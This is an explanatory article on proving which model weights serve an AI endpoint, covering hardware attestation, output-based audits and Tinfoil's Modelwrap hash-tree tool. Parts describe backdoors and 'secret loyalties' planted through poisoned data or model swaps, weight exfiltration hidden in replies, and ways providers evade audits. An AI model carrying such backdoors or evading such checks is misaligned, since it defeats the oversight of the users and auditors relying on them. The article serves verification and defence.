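# Remote attestation of which model weights serve an AI endpoint

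## The question and how remote attestation works

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded so that a distant party can check it. Organisations use it to keep compromised devices off their networks and to release secret keys only to machines in a known state. Companies that serve large AI models have been able to use it since 2023, when Nvidia added the necessary features to its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). In principle, it lets them show a customer which model is answering.

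When a developer's program sends a prompt to an endpoint, the network address at which a company offers a named model, the program receives some text, a count of the words processed and, usually, a field that repeats the model's name. The encrypted connection shows that the program reached a server holding the company's certificate. The name field is weak evidence of which model ran, because the provider's own software fills it in. The text is also weak evidence, because a fluent answer from a cheaper model looks much like one from the advertised model.

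### What decides the answer

Several things behind the endpoint together determine the reply, and a provider can change any of them without telling the caller. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving which model produced a response, catalogues the changes that save a provider money. They fall on six parts of the system:

- The weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, make up a model. A provider could serve a smaller or older model under the same name.
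- The number format sets how many bits each weight takes. Seventy billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. This reduction, called quantization, can alter answers.
- The serving code runs the weights. It can skip some of the model's layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier request.
- The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's own, often without showing it.
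- The sampling settings govern how the next word is picked from the model's probabilities. A related setting limits how much hidden reasoning the model does before it replies.
- The router decides which machine, and sometimes which model, receives a request. Under heavy load it may pick a cheaper one.

Song's formal description of a model configuration has fourteen components, some of which are needed only for the proof system. All except the weights take up little space, but changing the text splitter, the templates or the hidden prompts can change the output.

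The full claim to check is that the stated configuration, and no other, produced this response from this request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the general guarantee that a computer ran the program its owner names. Weaker claims are easier to support and still useful. A provider might show only that some machine behind the endpoint has loaded weights with a given fingerprint, or that this particular machine sent the reply, without revealing the system prompt.

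### Who wants to know

Customers have the most obvious interest in knowing which model they are served, because they pay by model name. Song argues that the visible text alone does not expose occasional substitutions of one model for another. A provider under load therefore has a motive to make them and little chance of being caught.

Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit, test models for dangerous abilities, and their findings hold only for the model they tested. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations, brought together more than a hundred researchers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the meeting, proof of which model version is running drew considerable attention because it looked feasible with current methods and commercially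 useful. Such proof would let an auditor learn whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version. It would also help developers notice if an employee or intruder had altered a model in service.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) address that last worry in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Some attackers would make a model worse, while others would make it serve them. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks of the second kind by how hard they are to detect. Evaluators can detect a general political slant by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. What they call a secret loyalty,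 where a model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger, is the hardest to detect.

An attacker might plant any of these by poisoning the training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main route. In a model swap, the attacker instead trains a corrupted copy separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. To guard against this, they recommend that developers sign each saved version of a model and periodically check that the served weights match a reference fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also describe a variant that takes less effort, in which the attacker swaps the system prompt and inserts the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

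A fingerprint check addresses only part of this concern. If someone poisoned the training data, the resulting weights still have a fingerprint, and an endpoint that serves them will pass. The check is also no use during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no stable fingerprint to compare with. But if auditors have searched one set of weights for backdoors, a match shows that their findings also apply to the copy in service.

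A matching fingerprint offers little protection against model tampering by the people who publish the reference fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives as a risk because they can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. One of their precedents is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which cars ran cleaner in regulators' tests than on the road.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

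The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Sixty-four characters can therefore identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights. However, a caller who finds a mismatch cannot tell whether the difference is large or trivial, because the hash of a 4-bit copy of a model is as unlike the original's as the hash of a completely different model.

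To sign messages digitally, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show that the message is true. A provider could sign a receipt stating that a certain model wrote a certain answer, but Song objects that this is a statement by the party whose cheating the caller wants to detect. Attestation avoids this problem by using a signing key that belongs to someone other than the provider.

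A commitment is a short published value that ties its publisher to particular data without revealing the data. A company that publishes the hash of its secret weights today cannot later pass off other weights as the same ones. A plain hash hides its contents only if they are hard to guess. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) states this condition for proprietary software. Weights easily meet the condition, but a short system prompt may be guessable, since an outsider can hash likely prompts until one matches. The usual remedy is to hash the prompt together with a long random string.

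### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a provider serves an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from a virtual machine on a rented server. The cloud operator runs the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory. This server has a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. A TEE can be a part of the processor, but here it is a whole virtual machine. An attestation could then run as follows.

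1. The operator launches the virtual machine. The processor hashes the memory the machine starts with and stores the result where neither the hypervisor nor the software inside can alter it. This hash is the measurement.
2. Software inside the virtual machine generates a key pair for encrypted connections. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. The caller picks a random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
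4. The machine hashes the nonce together with its public key and asks the processor for a report. The processor puts this hash in a field reserved for the purpose, beside the measurement.
5. A key that traces back to the chip maker signs the report. The signed message is the quote, which goes to the caller along with the machine's public key.
6. The caller follows a chain of certificates, each signed by the one above, from the signing key up to the chip maker's root certificate. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them and that the processor's firmware is recent enough.
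7. The caller compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects to see. It then recomputes the hash of its nonce and the public key and compares that too.
8. If everything matches, the caller encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The nonce stops an operator from presenting an old quote, recorded when the machine was still running the expected software. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, explains the limit of this protection. A nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the caller chose the number. The measurement in the report may date from the machine's start, weeks earlier, and the machine's state may change a moment after the signature. A timestamp could replace the nonce,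 but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the operator could set it to any time.

Binding the encryption key to the quote closes a more serious gap. Without steps 2 and 4, a dishonest provider could keep one correctly configured machine, forward every caller's nonce to it, and return its genuine quote while a different machine answered the prompts. With the public key inside the signed report, the caller can encrypt prompts to that key, and the substitute machine cannot decrypt them. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes this arrangement in Contrast, the company's software for protected cloud workloads. The signed report holds a digest of both the relying party's nonce and the key the virtual machine uses to secure its web connections.

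Step 7 depends on where the reference value comes from, and Imamura distinguishes three cases. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets identical files, the caller can compute the expected measurement independently. If the source is closed but the finished program is public, the caller can still hash the program. If neither is public, the caller must get the expected measurement from whoever wrote the software. A match then shows only that a program with that hash is running, not what the program does. Imamura traces this point to work from 2004, long before anyone applied it to language models.

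### The hardware in use

Intel's version for servers is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which Intel describes as isolating individual virtual machines in hardware to protect data and applications from unauthorized access. The protected machine, or trust domain, requests a report from the processor and passes it to a small signing program on the same physical server. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that this program, the quoting enclave, runs in its own TEE. It confirms that the report came from the same host, then signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. Anyone may verify the result and choose which checks to make. The verifier needs certificates and revocation lists from Intel, which Intel sets to expire 30 days after download.

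AMD calls its equivalent SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. The original SEV gave each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, so a hypervisor reading that memory gets only encrypted bytes, according to AMD. SEV-SNP also protects against an operator who tampers with the memory. The chip normally signs the attestation report with a key specific to that chip. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, Amazon's cloud uses this per-chip key on servers dedicated to one customer and another kind of key on shared servers. The chain of trust for both keys leads back to AMD.

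Large models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting only the central processor (CPU) would leave weights and prompts exposed once they reached the GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode, available on its Hopper and Blackwell generations, extends the protected area to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the host's CPU must support TDX or SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP on AMD machines. Data passes between the CPU and GPU either through an encrypted staging area in ordinary memory or, where both chips support it, over a directly encrypted link.

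The GPU has its own attestation, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Software inside the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. The GPU creates the signing key at start-up and certifies it with an identity key built into the device. The software checks the certificates with Nvidia and reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions. It then downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for those versions and compares them one by one. A remote caller has no direct contact with the GPU, so it relies on the software in the virtual machine to have made the check. The measurement from step 1 shows that this software was the right one.

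Separate services can also verify the two attestations. In the design that Intel documents for a TDX machine with an Nvidia GPU, Intel's verification service checks the virtual machine and Nvidia's checks the card. Song notes that attestation of this kind ties the check to particular Nvidia GPUs and does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

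Engineers describe these exchanges with a vocabulary that Birkholz and colleagues laid out for the IETF. Their architecture is informational rather than a binding standard, and it names roles instead of machines, since one company may fill several. Applied to an AI endpoint, the main roles look like this:

| Role | Task | Who usually fills it at an AI endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself, such as a quote | The machine that serves the model |
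| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against a policy | The caller's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Uses the verdict to decide whether to go ahead | The caller |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The publisher of the serving software, often the provider |

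The evidence can take two paths. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A caller who runs the checking software on their own computer acts as both relying party and verifier. Accepting someone else's verdict means trusting that verifier as well as the hardware.

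However the roles are assigned, the check depends on components that nobody attests. Birkholz and colleagues call these roots of trust, and an endorser must vouch for them because no evidence about them exists. For TDX, SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential mode, the endorser is the chip maker. According to Song, the caller then has to trust the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. An operator with physical access to the server has further ways to attack it.

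The last row of the table is a problem for a caller who doubts the provider, because the standard arrangement assumes that the relying party can trust the reference values it receives. Imamura drops that assumption and treats the software's developer as a possible adversary, who might supply forged or outdated reference values to make the wrong program pass. This is closer to the situation of a suspicious API customer, because the provider runs the attester, writes the software and often publishes the measurement that the software should have. Chip makers can vouch that the measurement is genuine, but they don't know whether it belongs to the advertised model.

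### Files that arrive after launch

The measurement in step 1 covers the memory the virtual machine starts with. AWS says it can validate the initial boot code, but the machine reads other files after that. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a server typically loads them from a disk or over the network once it is running. Two machines with identical measurements can therefore hold different models, unless the measured software controls which weights it will accept.

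Hardware makers and operating-system developers have faced this problem with ordinary programs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a layered start-up in which each stage measures the next before handing over control. Imamura describes how Linux can then continue the chain by hashing files as programs open them and adding each hash to a register that software can extend but never rewrite, such as those TDX provides. The same approach works for weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected software hashes the model once at start-up and signs the digest together with the verifier's nonce.

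Even a complete record of the files a machine has loaded does not show what the machine does next. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), a study of small sensors and similar hardware, explains that attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about later computation. Its remedy is for the device to also attest that a named function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

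The operator may also be able to get back into the protected virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and that its administrators can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine with full privileges. They worry that an administrator could read private data this way. An administrator might also use this access to replace the weights after the quote, so the measured software has to forbid such access if callers are to know which model is answering.

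### Built to protect prompts

Confidential computing, the practice of running programs inside TEEs so that data stays protected while in use, was developed to address a different concern. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the goal as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of data in use when a customer sends sensitive work to a public cloud. Nertney and Mandakolathur list privacy concerns and rules such as Europe's GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA among the reasons for the technology. In the public cloud setting, the customer writes the software and so already knows what should be running. The cloud company owns the data center, and attestation confirms that it has not interfered.

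With an AI endpoint, the person who needs assurance is an outsider who has seen neither the software nor the model, both of which the provider chooses. Birkholz and colleagues include a machine-learning model among their example uses, but in that example the model's owner does the checking, to protect a secret model from users who could steal it. The owner's service releases the decryption key only after the device has passed attestation.

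NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty fields that a verifier can report about a Hopper or similar GPU, including the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model, the nonce, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. None of the fields covers the contents of the GPU's memory, so none covers the weights. If the driver and firmware are the same, a GPU holding the advertised model and one holding a cheaper substitute pass the same check.

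## Testing an endpoint from its outputs

Many endpoints offer no attestation, so a customer who doubts one can only send prompts and study the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried the available tests against providers who want to avoid detection. In the revised version, they conclude that software-only tests are unreliable and recommend TEEs, whose effect on speed they also measured.

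### How a provider can evade a test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The serving code draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two replies from the same weights to the same prompt can therefore differ, so an auditor has to compare distributions of replies.

Cai and colleagues treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, assumed true until there is enough evidence to reject it, is that each reply *y* to a prompt *x* is drawn from the advertised model's distribution *P*(*y* | *x*). The alternative is that at least some replies come from a different distribution. A test may flag an honest provider, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a dishonest one. Its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest provider.

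They consider four kinds of evasive provider:

- One serves a quantized copy of the advertised model, which behaves almost identically.
- One sends a random share of requests to a cheaper model and answers the rest honestly.
- One recognises questions from public benchmarks and saves the genuine model for those.
- One withholds information that would help an auditor, such as the probabilities of the tokens.

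Comparing benchmark scores fails if the provider recognises the benchmark. Even if it doesn't, a quantized copy's score may differ from the original's by less than the normal variation between runs.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether text classifiers could tell a model's replies from those of its quantized copy. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. In a later experiment in *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fixed the random draws and found that slightly altered models often chose the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. This suggests the classifiers had very little to learn from.

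Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify its weights. The answer depends on the model's training and any system prompt, so a 4-bit copy gives the same name as the original, and a provider who has swapped in a different model can put the advertised name in the system prompt. A wrong answer isn't strong evidence of a swap, since models sometimes misname themselves after training on text that other models wrote.

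### Comparing distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more systematic approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor collects replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and asks whether both sets could come from one distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *P* is the trusted distribution and *Q* the endpoint's, then

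MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two replies from the trusted copy, *z* and *z*′ are two from the endpoint, E means the average over many draws, and *k* measures how alike two replies are. Gao and colleagues favour a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. The formula adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. If the sources are identical, the result is zero.

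Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 gave replies distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. They also released a million replies from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions, so that others could test their own methods.

The test does much worse when only some of the traffic goes to a substitute. Cai and colleagues found that it lost power when the provider substituted 20% of requests. The formula explains the loss. Suppose a share *ρ* of requests goes to a substitute with distribution *S*. The endpoint's distribution is then *Q* = (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρS*, and substituting this into the formula gives

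MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = *ρ*² × MMD²(*P*, *S*)

At 20% substitution, the quantity the auditor is trying to detect is only 4% of its value under full substitution, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples.

The problem is harder still because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the draws are), penalise repeated words, or add a default system prompt, often without documenting this. An auditor must allow for all this variation to avoid accusing honest companies, but doing so makes the test less likely to detect the wrong weights.

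*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measures how surprising each reply is to a local copy of the advertised model. For every token, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability and subtracts the value expected on average. It adds up these differences over the reply and divides by the standard deviation to get a score *z*. It then chooses the single temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, it simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most lenient result.

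On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the method had false-alarm rates of at most 6.9%. Cheating was simulated by mixing real replies from other models into honest ones. With 200 requests, 10% of them substituted, the method's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, neither the MMD test nor the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had any power on short replies. The second of these tests checks where each reply from the endpoint would rank among about a hundred replies from a local copy of the model.

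The substitutes that *API-TAIL* missed were close relatives of the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also treats 8-bit copies as legitimate, so it isn't designed to detect mild quantization.

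Detecting quantization requires carefully chosen prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of gateways (servers that forward requests to the machines running a model), tested a very small Qwen model at 16 and 4 bits. On a prompt that allowed many different replies, the test detected 42% of replies from the 4-bit copy. About 72 such queries would be enough to catch a provider who diverts a tenth of the traffic to that copy. On a more predictable prompt, the detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

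Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. These reveal more than the text, since quantization can shift a probability without changing the chosen word. But in the revised paper, Cai and colleagues argue that ordinary variation in production systems defeats tests that rely on log probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the final digits, and on a busy GPU that order depends on what other requests are running. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different replies.

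### Replaying a response

In replay, the checker runs the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. Comparing two independently generated replies would be of little use, since they would usually differ even if the models matched. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, therefore uses the provider's random seed, the number from which software generates all its random draws.

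It relies on a common way of sampling, which the open-source serving program vLLM uses. For each possible next token the model computes a raw score, called a logit. The software adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the seed can generate identical noise. A check then goes as follows:

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's whole reply into the trusted copy. Because the reply already exists, the copy can process every position at once, often three to five times faster than writing the text.
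2. At each position the checker adds the noise from the shared seed and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked.
3. If the provider's token is the same, that position scores zero. Otherwise its score is the gap between the two totals, (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T*·*g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t\**] + *T*·*g*[*t\**]), where ℓ is the logit, *g* the noise, *T* the temperature, *t̂* the checker's token and *t\** the provider's. A cap limits the effect of rare extreme values.
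4. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows how well the method separated honest from altered setups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup looks more suspicious than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

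| Alteration | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Working memory (KV cache) at 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The 4-bit copy, which text classifiers could hardly tell from the original, was detectable within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The small temperature change was much harder to detect here because the honest baseline combined different types of GPU. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

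Choosing a baseline is partly a matter of judgement. One honest setup ran the same model through a different software library and diverged about as much as the setup with 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the honest setup out of their main baseline, but a customer might reasonably accept it.

Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. A checker without the seed can measure only how surprising the reply is on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's. The check then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the substitution.

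At temperature zero no seed is needed, because the software always picks the token with the highest score. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five public endpoints serving Llama 3.1 8B, comparing about 500,000 tokens from each with a local 16-bit copy. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's looked like those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The audit could show that an endpoint departed from the reference but could not distinguish a cheaper model from a different template. A dishonest provider could also pass the audit by serving the genuine model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

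### Fingerprints of the computation

A provider can give the checker more evidence by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with little overhead. It takes the 128 largest values from the last layer, which rounding disturbs least, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes and covers 32 new tokens. The checker recomputes the activations and accepts small differences, such as those from rounding, that would change an ordinary hash.

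In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. It distinguished four models from one another and detected three hidden changes to the system prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos. With a changed prompt, at least 67 of the 128 values differed in order of magnitude, against a threshold of 38. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation was small. They expect subtler changes, such as slight prompt edits or a little extra training, to be much harder to detect.

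This sensitivity to prompts helps a checker who knows the expected prompt. But if the provider adds a confidential system prompt for legitimate reasons, an outsider's replay will fail even though the model is correct.

Fingerprints also don't prove that the large model generated the text. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run the large model once over the finished text, and send the fingerprints from that run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such methods as proof that the text could be reconstructed, not that the model generated it. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues) responds that a provider who cheats this way must still pay to run the large model. But it also reports that a single pass over finished text runs several times faster than generation, so the provider could still save money.

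The DiFR paper introduces Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint that shrinks the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither TOPLOC nor Activation-DiFR depends on a shared seed, but both require the provider to produce and send the fingerprints.

All these forms of replay require the weights and the full context, including any system prompt. Checking normal sampled replies token by token also requires the seed and the sampling procedure. A customer of a closed model lacks the weights, sees only part of the context and usually doesn't know the seed. The obstacles are smaller for open-weight models, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common sampling procedure so that any user can check their endpoints.

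### A wrong distribution that nobody intended

A provider has everything it needs to run replay itself, and faults at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show why it might want to. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted replies from Opus 4 and 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. A hidden bug in the compiler for those chips affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was in the step that selects the most likely tokens, and it could cause the software to drop the best candidate.

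Users had been complaining of worse answers, and some suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the bugs alone were responsible. According to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on its status page, Anthropic discovered the causes on September 12 and published its explanation on September 17.

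In the configuration and compiler faults, the software around the weights misbehaved, so a hash of the weights would still have matched. Attesting the serving software might not have helped either, if the reference value came from the same faulty build. Replaying the output on a correct reference system could have shown the problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar bug by making a sampler pick uniformly at random from the model's top few choices for 1% of tokens. Their usual average missed a mild version of this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that emphasised rare, large differences detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

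Rinberg and colleagues propose running such checks on a separate verification server within the provider's own systems. Their main concern is an intruder who steals the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. They estimate that, for a one-terabyte model sending out 1,000 gigabytes a day, their method would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. The same monitoring would detect bugs, but customers would still have to take the provider's word for the results.

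### Tests without the weights

Customers of closed models can use another endpoint as their reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers shadow APIs, third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. The study used the MMD test to compare three of them with the developers' official endpoints. On one service, the replies offered as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on sets of mathematics and science questions. The test is better at showing that a service differs from the official endpoint than at showing that it serves the same model, since passing shows only that the sampled replies were similar.

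*KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the limits of a model's knowledge, which also needs no weights. Its reference comes from one fixed provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Such comparisons can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer changes the model, the reference changes with it. For services that hide a model's reasoning and show only a summary, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries as evidence.

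An outsider can also watch an endpoint for changes without knowing which model it should be serving. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log probabilities over time. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* summarises this test and another that also needs only one output token per request. Both are cheap enough to run continually. A detected change may be an honest update, and finding no change doesn't show which model the provider served at the start. But an evaluator who tested a model in March can use such a monitor to see whether the endpoint has changed since, and so whether the results may be out of date.

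A monitor can also narrow down the cause of a complaint. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that its responses had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three product changes and stated that the API was unaffected. Customers who had been tracking the API themselves would have had some independent evidence of whether it was.

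## Binding published weights to a machine with Tinfoil's Modelwrap

Replaying a reply yields only a statistical score. Attestation would give a yes-or-no answer about the weights if the hardware's signed statement covered them. It normally doesn't, because a server reads the weights from disk after the hardware has taken its measurement. Tinfoil, a company that serves open-weight models from TEEs, published a remedy in February 2026 and updated its account in June. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes Modelwrap, a tool that makes the launch measurement cover both a hash of the weights the machine should load and the software that checks everything the machine reads from the model's disk against that hash.

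### From a commit to a disk image

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a hosting site. Each saved version of a repository there has a commit, an identifier that fixes the exact contents of every file. Modelwrap takes a repository name and a commit, downloads the files, and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums. It then packs them into a single image in EROFS, a read-only Linux file-system format, and computes one 32-byte hash for the whole image, called the root hash.

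An outsider who repeats the process must get the same root, so the image must be identical bit for bit. Different versions of the packing tools could arrange the same files differently. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the code's documentation, describes how the tool avoids this by packing the files inside a container, a bundle of software with its own digest, that holds exact versions of each packing tool. It also sets every hashing parameter explicitly, so changes to a tool's defaults can't affect the result. Users can skip the container, but their image then depends on the tools they have installed.

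According to Tinfoil's customer guide *Model weights*, the root depends only on the commit and a numbered schema, which is a frozen specification of the layout. If Tinfoil adopts a new layout, it adds a schema, so older packages remain reproducible.

The hashing also mixes in a salt, an extra string that Modelwrap derives from the repository's name and commit. Identical weights in two repositories therefore have different roots, so a caller has to compare roots for the same repository and commit.

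The image holds the repository's other model files as well as its weights, usually including the tables for splitting text into tokens and the chat template, which formats a conversation as the model expects. Endpoints with the same Modelwrap root therefore start from the same template, although a server setting could override it. Differing templates are a likely source of the differences in Karvonen and colleagues' audit.

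### The hash tree for 140 gigabytes

A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, lets software check each small piece of a file as it reads that piece. With a single hash over a 140-gigabyte file, the machine would have to read the whole file before trusting any of it, and whoever controls the disk could change the file afterwards.

Modelwrap uses the hash tree from dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks read-only disks. The data is split into blocks of 4,096 bytes, and SHA-256 turns each block into a 32-byte hash. Every 128 hashes fill another 4,096-byte block, which is hashed in turn, and this repeats until the remaining hashes fit in one block. The hash of that block is the root.

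For 140 gigabytes of weights, leaving aside the little that the file system adds, the tree has these levels:

| Level | Number of blocks | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 |
| Hashes of the weights | 267,029 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128 |
| Second level of hashes | 2,087 | 267,029 ÷ 128 |
| Third level of hashes | 17 | 2,087 ÷ 128 |
| Top block | 1 | 17 ÷ 128 |

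Each result is rounded up to a whole block. The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 gigabytes, which is 0.79% of the weights. This share hardly varies with model size because it is close to the sum 1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + …, which equals 1/127. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on its own packages.

To check one block of weights from scratch, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the level above. It then hashes the block that contains that entry, and continues upwards until it reaches the root. This takes five hashes covering about 20 kilobytes in total. Neighbouring blocks share most of the path, so reading the file in order takes little more than one hash per block.

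Changing a single bit of the weights changes the hash of its block, which then no longer matches the tree, and altering the tree to fit would change the root. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, a read fails if the kernel cannot verify the block all the way up to the root. vLLM, the serving program in Tinfoil's examples, would then receive a disk error instead of the altered data. It needs no changes because it reads files in the usual way and the kernel does the checking. Tinfoil points out that Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their operating system.

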